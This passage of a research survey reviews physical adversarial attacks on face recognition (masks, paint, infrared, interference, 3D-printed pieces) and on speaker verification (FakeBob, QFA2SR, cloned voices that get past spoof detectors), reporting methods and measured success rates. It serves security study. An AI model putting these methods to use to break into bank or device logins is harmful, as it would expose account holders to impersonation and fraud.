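The system reported an identity only after it had recognised the person in seven frames out of ten. It identified one of the 30 volunteers when they wore the adversarial fabric mask, but at least 25 when they wore each of the four masks without an adversarial pattern. The match threshold allowed a false match rate of 1%, so a stricter one would have let more people evade recognition.

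The live test was white-box. To test transfer, Zolfi and colleagues ran the recorded footage through networks they had not used to design the mask, and got similar results. However, these networks were closely related, since all used the ResNet design. In digital tests, a mask designed on a 100-layer network reduced the average score to 0.168 on a 50-layer network and 0.282 on an 18-layer one, so transfer was weaker when the networks differed more.

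The attack also has a fairly simple remedy if the operator expects it. When the researchers used software to draw a plain blue mask over the printed one in the footage, recognition rose from 5.72% to 57.3%, about the same as for a real blue mask.

### How attackers deal with an unknown model

A pattern optimised on a substitute model may exploit a peculiarity of that model that the target does not share. Many attackers therefore use several networks at once, called an ensemble, and minimise the average of their scores:

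(1/N) Σ cos(Fᵢ(A(x, p)), tᵢ), over the N networks

Zolfi and colleagues found that a mask designed on an ensemble of networks was no better against any one network than a mask designed on that network alone, but it worked well across all of them. The random changes in pose and lighting similarly help a mask work across different physical conditions. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) adds that patterns designed without accounting for the camera's lens, sensor and compression lose much of their effect in real pictures.

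Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested this approach on a commercial face recognition camera whose model they did not know. Their attack, DiPA, shows a pattern on a smartphone that the user holds near the mouth. They designed the patterns using an ensemble of ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, and made five for each of five live volunteers. They tested each pattern five times, for a total of 125 trials for each version of the method.

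The best version stopped the camera from identifying the volunteer in 56% of trials. Three older attacks, shown on the same kind of screen, succeeded in 24% to 28%. A black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so the attack did not work only by covering part of the face. The version without the smoothness term succeeded in only 48% of trials, although Leonenkova and colleagues had expected the term to be unnecessary on a screen, which does not have a printer's limits. The experiment shows that dodging can transfer to a commercial product, but one camera and five people are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often.

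### Makeup and face paint

Makeup is less conspicuous than a sticker, and researchers have tried it for both goals. Wei and colleagues describe Adv-Makeup (2021), which uses a neural network to draw natural-looking eye shadow that fools a face model. ImU (2023) uses lipstick for impersonation. It needs photographs of both the attacker and the target, and the attacker must rerun the optimisation for each new pair.

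Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, wanted a dodging pattern that anyone could paint on in a few minutes, so they limited the search to stripes and chevrons. A computer program varied only the width, angle and colours, drawing each pattern over stored photographs and adjusting it to lower the scores. They then used an image generator, GPT-5.2, to show the best patterns as real paint on a face.

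In these generated pictures, the best chevron pattern reduced the average accuracy of ten networks to 26.2%. The researchers also painted it on 20 live volunteers and photographed them in five poses and at two distances. Average accuracy fell only from 99.5% without paint to 80.2% with it. A random pattern reduced accuracy to 94.9%, so optimising the pattern helped, but much less than in simulation.

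The results also differed greatly between networks. The researchers had designed the chevrons on TransFace, a newer transformer network, but it still recognised the painted volunteers with 90.7% accuracy in this white-box test. The same pattern reduced the accuracy of one version of the older FaceNet to 48.7%. In this experiment, the robustness of the target network mattered more than whether the attacker had a copy of that network.

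The photographs were probably easier to recognise than pictures from a street camera, because the researchers took all of each person's pictures on the same day, in good light. The paint did move the scores towards the threshold, so a stricter system might have rejected more of them. Several volunteers said they could not unlock their own phones with Face ID while wearing a pattern. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not test it systematically.

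### Infrared, projected light and interference

Many cameras pick up infrared light, which people cannot see, and record it as a faint purple. In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) fitted small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap to light up spots on the wearer's face. When used for dodging, the lamps were bright enough to stop the software from locating the wearer's facial features. It found no face in any frame of a five-second video.

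Impersonation required more precision. A program used a full copy of FaceNet to choose the position, size and brightness of each spot so that the wearer's template would move closer to the target's. The wearer then adjusted the lamps for up to ten minutes while the computer showed how close he was.

FaceNet measures the squared distance *d* between templates, where a smaller value means a closer match. For templates of length 1, the equivalent cosine score is s = 1 − d/2, so the researchers' threshold of 1.242 corresponds to a score of about 0.38. One live wearer tried to impersonate four targets and passed the threshold for all of them, though only barely for one. But the researchers had chosen the targets from people the network already rated as similar to him. His scores rose from 0.32–0.36 to 0.38–0.46.

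In simulations with photographs of three attackers, success depended heavily on how similar the network already rated the attacker and the target. The program found a working pattern for about 75% of targets with a starting similarity score between 0.30 and 0.38, about 47% of those between 0.225 and 0.30, and 14% to 19% of those between 0.15 and 0.225. The simulations excluded targets with lower scores. An attacker with infrared lamps therefore has a realistic chance mainly against people whom the network already rates as similar to him. The lamps may also be harmful. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the light on the skin was about 50% stronger than sunlight, so they did not recruit more wearers.

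A projector can produce more detailed patterns than a few lamps. Wei and colleagues describe two projector-based systems. ALPA (2020) uses a camera to align the projected pattern with the face and correct its colours. ProjAttacker (2025) also models how skin reflects light and how the camera processes the picture. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that ProjAttacker needs special equipment and controlled lighting, which would make it hard to use in public.

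Another attack disturbs the camera's electronics instead of changing the face. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, used a radio signal near an unmodified phone to produce coloured vertical stripes in its pictures. The phone filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, not live people, with and without the interference, and the researchers ran the clips through seven recognition models. The table shows the false non-match rates at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

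| Model | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.58% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.12% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Two larger ArcFace models | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.66% | 100% |

DINOv3, the only model that failed completely, is a general-purpose image model, not a specialised face network. The two larger ArcFace models made no errors. The test also compared frames from the same clip with one another, whereas a login compares a new picture with a template from an earlier day.

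Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that the interference made some faces match other people, for up to 96% of identities on one model at a false match rate of 5%. At that rate, an ordinary face compared with 49 strangers would match at least one of them about 92% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The attacker also cannot choose whom to match, so this result is very weak evidence for impersonation.

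### 3D-printed faces on phones and access systems

The strongest evidence for impersonation comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested 3D-printed pieces of a face that volunteers stuck to their skin, covering the eyes and nose. Their method, AT3D, needs a photograph of the person being impersonated but no access to the face recognition system.

A computer stores a 3D face as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and the eyes-and-nose piece contained 35,709 corner points. An optimiser that can move each point separately tends to produce jagged surfaces that fool only the substitute model. Yang and colleagues therefore used a statistical model of human faces, in which an average face plus a weighted mixture of typical variations gives the shape *S* and the colours *T*:

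S = S̄ + B₁α + B₂β and T = T̄ + B₃τ

The bars mark the averages, and the matrices B hold typical variations in identity, expression and colour. The optimiser changes only the 224 weights in α, β and τ, so the result always looks roughly like a human face. The researchers started from the target's weights and used the attacker's pose so that the piece would fit.

They first compared this approach with others in digital tests on 400 pairs of people. In the tests shown in the table, the attacker has a full copy of ArcFace and tries to impersonate the target by changing the area around the eyes and nose.

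| Method | ArcFace (white-box) | Three other open models (transfer) | Commercial service (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | 100% | 49–67% | 10.75% |
| Flat patch, varied conditions | 99.5% | 74–88% | 36.25% |
| 3D mesh, separate points | 96.75% | 78–86% | 75% |
| 3D mesh, face weights | 100% | 82–95% | 87% |

All four methods work almost perfectly against the known model, so the white-box results can't be used to predict how badly the flat patches do on the commercial service.

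For the physical test, the researchers formed 50 attacker-target pairs and printed a piece for each. They sent photographs of the volunteers to face comparison services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent. On average, the printed pieces raised the similarity score with the target from 22 to 82 on one service, from 9 to 84 on another, and from 24 to 75 on the third. Four commercial liveness services accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50 attacks as real faces.

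The team also tested two phones and two access control systems, all with depth cameras and their own liveness checks. On one device, 33 of the 50 volunteers scored above the threshold for their target, and 23 of them also passed the liveness check. The other three devices accepted six, seven and three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate for the lowest of these results could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The researchers did not name the devices or say which results came from the phones.

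It is less clear how much of this success is due to an adversarial example in the usual sense. In the digital tests with ResNet50 as the known model, attacks optimised from random noise fooled the commercial service in 45.25% of cases, compared with 84.75% for those that started from the target's own features. The finished piece is therefore partly a mask of the target, which would also explain why it transfers so well, because any good network should respond to a real resemblance. The physical tests compared the printed pieces only with a bare face, so they don't show how much the optimisation added over an ordinary 3D print of the target's eyes and nose.

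### Dodging to protect privacy

Some researchers develop dodging methods to protect people from unwanted face searches. The best-known example is Fawkes, a program that Shan, Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020. It "cloaks" photographs before their owner posts them online, making small changes that move each photograph's template towards that of a different person. If a company uses the cloaked photographs to learn the owner's face, its system learns the wrong features and should fail to recognise the owner in a new, unaltered picture. The developers reported more than 95% protection in their tests.

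Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues disputed this in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). They argued that companies have the advantage because a user cloaks a photograph once, and the cloak must then work against every model anyone builds later. A company can keep the photograph until a better model is available, or use the public cloaking program to make examples and train a model to resist them. The researchers showed that both strategies worked against Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey.

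The critics have the stronger case on lasting protection, because their argument applies to any change that a user cannot revise after posting. Cloaking may still work against a system that nobody updates, but Wei and colleagues consider methods that edit finished pictures more vulnerable to re-identification than methods that change the camera or the person's appearance. Cloaking also gives no protection when a stranger takes the picture, which is one reason Borsukiewicz and colleagues turned to face paint. A wearer can change the paint each day, but a better model can still search old footage years later. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face is usually simpler and hides people better, and they present their patterns as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

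### How strong is the evidence for each goal?

There is good evidence that dodging works when the attacker knows the model and can cover a large part of the face. Live volunteers avoided recognition with hats and masks, and control tests show that the patterns mattered. Dodging sometimes works against unknown models too, but the results vary. Phone screens worked in roughly half of the trials, while painted faces had only a small effect on the better networks. An operator searching for wanted people should expect some of them to avoid recognition this way, though many could do as well with an ordinary disguise.

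The evidence for impersonation is much thinner. The infrared attack worked for one wearer against a known model and targets who already resembled him. The 3D-printed pieces did fool commercial products, so newer face recognition is not immune, but this result comes from one team, and the device tests were small. Most physical attacks have not been tested on commercial products. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 works that used laboratory set-ups and only four that tested complete systems such as phones. To open a particular person's account, a thief would at present do better with a realistic partial mask of that person than with a coloured pattern on glasses or a hat.

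## How can speech be optimised to pass as another speaker?

To get past a bank's voice login, an attacker can record his own voice and add faint noise computed by an optimisation program. Listeners still recognise the attacker, but the system accepts the recording as the customer's voice. A cloned voice, by contrast, sounds like the customer to listeners too.

### What the attacker computes

Let *x* be the attacker's recording, stored as sound samples between −1 and 1, and let δ be the disturbance. S(x + δ) is the match score of the altered recording against the customer's template, and τ is the threshold. The attacker looks for a δ that satisfies

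S(x + δ) ≥ τ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The limit ε keeps the attacker's own voice recognisable and the added noise low. A higher limit makes the attack easier, but people are more likely to hear the noise. Researchers usually report the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). The speech has 1,000 times the power of the noise at 30 dB, but only ten times at 10 dB.

### The first attack on a neural voice verifier

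Human mimicry is a fairly weak attack. Kamel and colleagues cite a 2013 test in which professional impersonators raised a system's false acceptance rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues showed in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a computed disturbance can be far more effective. They attacked an "end-to-end" verifier, in which one network learns the whole task. The network computes a template for the new recording, compares it with the average template of the enrolment recordings, and outputs the probability that the same person spoke.

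The researchers had a full copy of the network. They altered the acoustic features that the network takes as input, which describe the energy of the speech at different frequencies, with a single gradient step that increased the network's error. For a stranger's recording, a larger error means a higher probability of acceptance. They then reconstructed sound from the altered features. They tried two kinds of features on two collections of speech.

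| Speech collection | Features | False match rate, original speech | False match rate, altered speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO | Mel-spectrum | 1.46% | 69.76% |
| YOHO | MFCC | 4.88% | 94.63% |
| NTIMIT | Mel-spectrum | 10.98% | 79.19% |
| NTIMIT | MFCC | 1.73% | 82.08% |

The attack partly transferred between models. Speech altered using a model trained on NTIMIT raised the false match rate of a model trained on YOHO from 12% to 46%, even though the two models also used different features. Eight listeners judged each of 50 pairs of original and altered recordings. They heard both recordings, then one of them again, and correctly identified the repeated one 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

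The verifiers were weak by a bank's standards, since they correctly judged only 82% to 88% of unaltered test recordings. The researchers also did not play any of the altered speech through a loudspeaker.

### FakeBob, an attack that needs only the scores

Banks don't hand out their models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, therefore assumed an attacker who can submit recordings and read the scores and decisions, but knows nothing else about the system. Against a verification system, their attack, FakeBob, minimises

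f(x) = max{ τ − S(x), −κ }

The quantity τ − S(x) is how far the score falls below the threshold. The constant κ sets how far above the threshold the program should push the score, which helps if a loudspeaker or a different system will later lower the score.

The attacker knows neither the threshold τ nor the gradient and has to estimate both. To estimate the threshold, the program starts with a recording that the system rejects. It sets a target slightly above the recording's score and alters the recording until its score reaches that target. If the system still rejects the recording, the program raises the target and repeats the process. Once the system accepts the recording, the program uses its current score as the estimate. For a system with a threshold of 1.45, the estimate was 1.47. Each estimate took at most about 13 minutes.

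To estimate the gradient, FakeBob uses a method called natural evolution strategies. The program generates 25 random noise patterns and the exact opposite of each, which makes 50 patterns *u*. It adds each one faintly to the recording, submits all 50 versions and computes

∇f(x) ≈ (1 / 50σ) · Σ f(x + σuⱼ) uⱼ

where σ sets the strength of the noise. If a pattern raises the score and its opposite lowers it, the program moves the recording towards that pattern. The sum combines all 25 comparisons into a rough direction for every sample at once. Testing each sample separately would take 48,000 queries for three seconds of speech. The program then changes every sample by a small step, cuts back any change larger than ε and repeats the process, at a cost of 50 queries per round.

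The 2016 eyeglasses team had used particle swarm optimisation when they had only scores to work with. Chen and colleagues tried that method on voices, and it succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 99% for FakeBob. Swarm optimisation worked reliably only when the attacker's unaltered voice already scored close to the threshold.

### How well FakeBob worked

The researchers classified attacks by five factors: whether the attacker wants to pass as a chosen person or as anyone enrolled, whether the attacker and victim are the same sex, whether the attacker submits a file or plays the sound aloud, which recognition task the system performs, and whether the system returns scores. These give 40 distinct scenarios, and the researchers tested 16 of them.

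The table shows verification results when the attacker submits audio files directly to each system, which returns a score. The i-vector and GMM systems use older statistical methods, and the x-vector system uses a neural network.

| System | Success rate | Average queries, same sex | Average queries, different sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector | 99% | 1,550 | 6,750 |
| GMM | 99% | 1,500 | 2,400 |
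| x-vector | 100% | 2,200 | 6,800 |

The disturbance was faint, with a signal-to-noise ratio above 31 dB. The thresholds were very lenient, with false match rates of about 10%. When the researchers set the i-vector system's threshold at its equal error rate of 2.2%, FakeBob still succeeded 99% of the time but needed about 6,000 queries on average instead of 4,200. They did not test these systems near the false match rate of 1 in 10,000 that NIST requires. The experiment also involved only five victims and four impostors, too few to show much about how success varies from voice to voice.

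The test on Talentedsoft, a commercial service, was stricter, with a false match rate of 0.15%. The service returned scores. The researchers enrolled five speakers and attacked each with recordings of 20 other speakers. All 100 attacks succeeded, after an average of about 2,500 queries.

Microsoft Azure's service was harder to attack because it returned only a decision and a rough confidence level. The researchers built altered recordings on their own GMM system and hoped they would also fool Azure. When Azure had to pick the speaker from five enrolled people or reject the recording, 26% of the attacks passed as the chosen victim. These recordings were much noisier, at 6.8 dB. Allowing still more noise raised the success rate to 34%.

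Azure's verification service, which required a fixed phrase, accepted one of 200 altered recordings. It returned an error for 190 because they were too noisy, and rejected the other nine. The reported success rate of 10% counts only the ten recordings that didn't produce an error. Across all 200, the rate was 0.5%.

### What people heard

In an online study, 161 people compared pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking. They answered "same" for 54.6% of pairs in which one recording had a FakeBob disturbance and 53.7% of pairs of unaltered recordings of one speaker. On average, the disturbance did not hide the attacker's identity, but the listeners were poor at recognising strangers' voices even in unaltered recordings.

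A second test asked 108 people whether recordings sounded noisy. They heard noise in 10.7% of unaltered recordings and 20.2% of those with a faint disturbance. When the disturbance was strong enough to work through a loudspeaker, they heard noise in 84.8% of recordings. An attacker therefore has to choose between a disturbance that people rarely notice and one that works when played aloud.

An attacker gains little by keeping the noise low if nobody is listening, as may be the case on an automated phone line. Hwang and colleagues point out that FakeBob needs some of its queries to keep the altered speech close to the original recording. Their own attack drops this requirement.

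### Loudspeakers, rooms and telephone lines

When an attacker plays altered speech aloud, the microphone picks up roughly

r ∗ (x + δ) + n

where *n* is background noise and *r* is the room impulse response, which describes how sound travels from the loudspeaker to the microphone. The symbol ∗ means that the direct sound and all its delayed, weakened reflections add together. If a reflection travels one metre further than the direct sound, it arrives about three milliseconds later, a shift of 47 samples at the usual sampling rate. The disturbance depends on many small changes that all push the score the same way, so a shifted copy can cancel part of the effect. The loudspeaker and microphone also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

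*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ranks the telephone network as the hardest route for an attacker, because a phone call adds compression and irregular timing. Playback through the air is the next hardest, followed by direct submission of a file.

FakeBob used stronger disturbances instead of modelling the room. The altered speech was played through a portable loudspeaker, recorded on an iPhone and submitted to an i-vector system with five enrolled speakers.

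| Distance from loudspeaker to phone | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | 100% | 0% |
| 2 m | 70% | 5% |
| 4 m | 40% | 10% |
| 8 m | 10% | 32% |

At one metre, white noise as loud as the speech reduced the success rate to 20%, but the system then rejected 40% of genuine speakers. On Azure, 70% of the recordings worked after playback, but the researchers had used only recordings that had already fooled Azure as files. If 26% of recordings fool Azure as files and 70% of those work after playback, about 18% succeed overall.

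Later attacks account for room acoustics during optimisation, much as the designers of hats and masks accounted for changes in pose and light. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *AS2T*, modelled several kinds of distortion while computing the disturbance. Even so, many attacks lose much of their effect when played aloud. Kamel and colleagues describe a white-box attack on an x-vector system that used an estimated room response and succeeded 98% of the time when submitted as a file, but 50% of the time after playback.

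### One disturbance for any sentence

FakeBob computes a new disturbance for each recording, so it cannot respond quickly if the bank asks the caller to read a random sentence. The FakeBob paper suggests such prompts as a defence and predicts that the attack would fail if there were enough possible sentences.

A universal disturbance gets around this problem. The attacker searches for a single δ that works for many recordings *x* and many room responses *r*, by minimising the average

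E[ f(r ∗ (x + δ)) ]

*Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) reports an average success rate above 80% with a disturbance about 34 dB below the speech. The researchers also built a version to withstand room acoustics, using acoustic responses from 100 simulated positions. It remained effective when tested on 20 other positions, though these were also simulated.

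*Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a disturbance designed for systems that display a text for the user to read. The attacker reads the text aloud while a separate loudspeaker plays the disturbance. This attack is probably harder for a replayed-speech check to detect, because the words come from a live person. The researchers also had to keep the disturbance from interfering with the software that checks the words.

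Kamel and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on a physical attack that needs no loudspeaker. People spoke through plastic pipes, and a program had chosen each pipe's dimensions so that its resonance would make the speaker's voice resemble the target's. The attack worked 60% of the time, but only if the speaker's natural pitch was already close to the target's.

### An attack without trial queries

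Three members of the FakeBob team later looked for a way to build the whole attack before contacting the target system. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has public speech collections and some recordings of the victim, which need not be those used for enrolment. The attacker enrols the victim in substitute systems on his own computer and optimises the speech against them.

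Simple transfer works badly with voices. Success against most target systems was below 6%, even when the substitute had the same design and training data. The researchers therefore used an ensemble of four substitutes, as some designers of face attacks do. Systems score on different scales, and a plain sum would let the one with the largest numbers dominate. At each step, they therefore rescaled each system's loss *fₖ* by its running mean μₖ and standard deviation sₖ:

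Σ (fₖ − μₖ) / sₖ

They also randomly changed the recording during optimisation by adding echoes and noise, altering its speed, and deleting short stretches or bands of frequencies. In most tests, these changes improved transfer more than anything else.

The table compares QFA2SR with an ordinary gradient attack built on one substitute. In every case, the attacker's recordings of the victim differed from those used for enrolment.

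| Service and task | Ordinary gradient attack | QFA2SR |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, ten enrolled speakers | 12.7% | 82.8% |
| iFlytek, ten enrolled speakers | 15.5% | 39.5% |
| TalentedSoft, ten enrolled speakers | 6.5% | 27.4% |
| Azure, verification with a fixed phrase | 13.0% | 61.9% |
| Jingdong, verification with a fixed phrase | 12% | 66% |

With up to four submissions, the success rate on Jingdong rose to 96%. The researchers also played altered speech to three voice assistants from 1.5 metres away in a meeting room. The speech passed as the enrolled user's in 60% of attempts on Google Assistant, 46% on Apple's Siri and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie. Only six volunteers took part, so these rates are rough.

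The disturbances were much louder than FakeBob's faintest ones, at about 11 to 12 dB for submitted files. The 126 listeners judged the altered voice and the victim's to be the same person's in only 20% of answers, compared with 39.3% for cloned voices. The altered speech probably sounded noisy, but listeners were not asked about that.

### Do the words matter?

The sounds in a phrase may affect how much a disturbance changes the speaker's template. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a different attack, on the speech-to-text program DeepSpeech. They altered recordings of 109 speakers until DeepSpeech transcribed them as one of 16 chosen phrases. They then checked whether two voice recognition networks still matched each altered recording to its speaker, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

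| Phrase that DeepSpeech transcribed | Still matched, ECAPA-TDNN | Still matched, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| "open the door" | 100% | 100% |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 99.1% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| "pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs" | 86.3% | 94.7% |
| A 19-word sentence with many consonant clusters | 44.4% | 71.6% |

Dar and colleagues conclude that longer phrases weaken the match, and that hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh" are especially unstable. The evidence for hissing sounds is weaker than the evidence for length, since the phrase about the sea fish consists largely of such sounds and almost every recording of it still matched. Longer phrases also tended to need a louder disturbance, so the study does not clearly separate the effect of the sounds from the effect of the disturbance.

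The study measures how much altering a recording weakens its match to the speaker. This is closer to dodging than to impersonation, so it doesn't show which phrases would make it easier to pass as a chosen victim. The results do suggest a problem for systems that check both the speaker and the words. If an attacker altered a stolen recording of a customer so that the software transcribed it as a short prompted phrase, the recording might still match her voice. The researchers tested this only with files and a full copy of DeepSpeech, and they compared each altered recording with its own original. A real login compares it with speech from another day, which is harder to match.

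### A bank that answers only yes or no

FakeBob's method fails against a bank that returns only accept or reject. The bank will normally reject all fifty faint variations of a rejected recording, so the opposite noise patterns cancel and the estimated gradient is zero. The threshold search also needs scores. Even if the scores leaked, a bank that locked the account after five failed attempts would stop the attack before it finished its first round of 50 queries.

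Other search methods work from decisions alone, but they need even more attempts. Chen and colleagues list one, Occam, that succeeded every time on Azure and Jingdong with about 10,000 queries. Jingdong allowed 500 queries a day and charged 500 yuan per 1,000, so a single attack would take 20 days and cost 5,000 yuan. A bank that limits attempts per account would block this attack too, and no customer makes thousands of failed logins.

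The same restrictions are much less effective against QFA2SR, which needs no answers from the bank's system while the attacker prepares the recording. The Jingdong result shows that four attempts can be enough. The attack's success depends on how closely the bank's system resembles the substitutes, and success rates from 27% to 83% on commercial services suggest that an attacker could not predict the outcome well.

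The attacker also has to get the sound to the bank. The FakeBob and QFA2SR papers tested attacks using submitted files or loudspeakers, but not phone calls. A bank's phone line is therefore probably harder to attack than these figures suggest. An app is more exposed if the attacker can mount an injection attack.

QFA2SR requires recordings of the customer, and an attacker who has those could clone her voice instead. In the 2023 tests, an older cloning program did worse than QFA2SR, succeeding 10% of the time on Azure and 40% on Jingdong. Cloning has since improved, and Kamel and colleagues now consider it the more practical threat because it works without access to the model and often fools human listeners too.

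## Do cloned voices get past voice authentication?

FakeBob's recordings were fitted to one verifier, but an attacker can skip that step with a cloned voice because a good clone already resembles the customer. Leading suppliers of voice authentication therefore add a spoof detector, and whether a clone gets through now depends largely on that detector.

### How programs copy a voice

In a typical text-to-speech program, one network turns written text into a spectrogram, guided by a list of numbers that describes the target's voice. A second network, called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. Voice conversion programs start from a recording of the attacker instead. They keep the words and replace the characteristics of the attacker's voice with the target's.

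Early voice-cloning programs needed hours of the target's speech. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) puts the requirement at about 15 minutes. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares six current programs, of which two need as little as 30 seconds and the most demanding need up to 30 minutes. Training an open-source program on one voice takes ten minutes to two hours, and commercial services charge from $0.73 to about $645 per voice.

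Some programs skip this training and copy a voice from only a few seconds of speech, according to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the full report on a competition in detecting fake speech. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) describes clones based on a single sentence, all of which scored above 0.70 on a neural speaker verifier. More audio can still produce a better clone.

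### Why a verifier accepts a good clone

A speaker verifier only compares the new template with the stored one. A cloning program tries to reproduce the pitch, resonance and accent that distinguish the target from other people, and the template captures much the same things, so a better clone produces a closer match. Developers train the verifier to tell people apart, so it doesn't learn to detect artificial voices. They also train it to ignore differences between microphones and rooms, which may make it ignore the traces that cloning leaves.

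Hong and colleagues measured how often cloned voices pass verification at a strict threshold. They took 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers and trained three open-source cloning programs on each voice. Their verifier used the ECAPA-TDNN design, and they set its threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the level NIST requires.

| Type of cloning program | Clones accepted | Average match score |
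|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech, program A | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Text-to-speech, program B | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two recordings of the same real person usually score between 0.6 and 0.8, and many clones fall within that range. Clones from even the weakest program passed over 4,000 times as often as a stranger's own voice would.

Hong and colleagues describe their target as commercial speaker verification, but they trained the verifier themselves on VoxCeleb, so the test is only indirect evidence about the products banks buy. They also do not report how often the verifier refused genuine speakers. Each program had 20 minutes of speech to learn from, so the results do not show what an attacker could do with 30 seconds.

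### The three checks in a strict voice login

Kamel and colleagues trace the first documented attack on voice authentication to the 1990s, when researchers simply replayed a recording. A system can block most replays by asking the caller to say a random phrase. In the strictest form of voice login, a recording *x* must then pass three checks:

S(x) ≥ τ, and D(x) ≥ τ_D, and W(x) = w

S(x) is the verifier's match score and τ is its threshold. D(x) is the spoof detector's score, which is higher for speech that seems human, and τ_D is the detector's threshold. W(x) is the text that speech-to-text software produces, and *w* is the phrase the system requires.

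Asking the caller to say a random phrase does not stop an attacker with a text-to-speech program, who can type in the phrase and play it in the cloned voice within seconds. If the verifier accepts the clone, only the spoof detector can stop the attacker. A careful bank also limits failed attempts and tells the caller only whether each attempt was accepted or rejected.

### How the 2023 attack fooled spoof detectors

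Kassis and Hengartner, of the University of Waterloo, looked for a way past all three checks under these restrictions. They first tried a transfer attack, computing the perturbations on a substitute detector. Against the four detectors most robust to noise, a common gradient method got at most 3.4% of clones accepted, hardly more than without perturbations.

They then looked for cues that many detectors rely on, one of which was silence. People breathe in before they speak, and a microphone picks up faint noise even when nobody is talking. Cloned speech often lacks these sounds, and the gaps between its words can be too long.

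Another cue was spectral balance, which is how speech energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Most of the energy is at low frequencies, where the researchers expected detectors to be most accurate. Changing the balance gives more weight to frequencies where the detectors are less accurate. The last cue was background noise. A cloning program can leave its own noise at particular frequencies, and its output lacks a room's natural noise and echo.

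The researchers wrote a program that makes a clone more like a real recording in these respects. It needs no contact with the target system and takes about four seconds per clip. A final step uses a substitute verifier to bring the clone closer to the victim's template.

They tested it on 14 published spoof detectors, five verifiers and two commercial speech-to-text services. The detectors were among the best available at the time, with equal error rates between about 0.8% and 5% on standard tests. To choose the clones, the researchers listened to a few thousand recordings from a 2019 competition and kept 474 that they thought could fool people and speech-to-text software. These came from 13 cloning methods and imitated 48 speakers. This selection favours the attacker, though a real attacker can also discard the worst clones.

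| What the researchers tested | Plain clones accepted | Altered clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust detector | 1.89% | 11.6% |
| The other 13 detectors | 1.9–4.0% | 12–66% |
| Most robust detector, over the telephone | 1.52% | 6.03% |
| Seven other detectors, over the telephone | 8–14% | 22–57% |
| Five verifiers | 60–99.8% | 65–100% |

The most robust detector used wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns general features of speech from large collections of recordings before it is trained to spot fakes. The other detectors did not all rely on the same cues. Replacing the silence at the start and end of each clip raised one detector's acceptance rate from 2.3% to 15.6% but had no real effect on another's.

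For the telephone test, the researchers sent the clips by phone to a call centre they had set up, recorded them as they arrived and ran the detectors on the recordings. A phone line removes the higher frequencies, which roughly halved the attack's success against the best detector. The researchers tested only the detectors this way, so we can't tell from this test how often a caller would have passed all three checks.

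The weaknesses were hard to fix. When the researchers removed silence from the recordings so that a detector could not rely on it, the detector's equal error rate rose to about 24% even without an attack. A version that ignored high frequencies accepted 0.63% of unaltered clones but 11.18% of altered ones.

The changes made the clones sound less like the victim. Twenty listeners compared pairs of recordings and judged the speakers to be different in 18% of pairs with two genuine recordings of the same person, 30% of pairs with a plain clone, and 50% of pairs with an altered clone.

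### What repeated attempts add up to

Kassis and Hengartner counted how many altered clips passed both a given verifier and a given detector. They multiplied this share by 0.86, the average share of 25 altered clips that still produced the right text, to get the chance *p* of passing all three checks in one attempt. The chance of getting in at least once in *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When Amazon's verifier is combined with a detector called RawDarts, an attacker has about a 2.8% chance of success per attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 8.1% in three attempts and 15.6% in six.

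The formula assumes that each attempt is independent, which the researchers justify by pointing to the many cloning programs and recordings an attacker could use. But if an attacker keeps using one program and one set of recordings, a detector that rejects his first clone will probably reject the next one for the same reason. In the extreme case, 2.8% of attackers have clones that always pass and the rest have clones that never do, so six attempts are no better than one. The true figure for a persistent attacker with a single program probably lies between 2.8% and 15.6%, and switching programs between attempts would move it closer to 15.6%.

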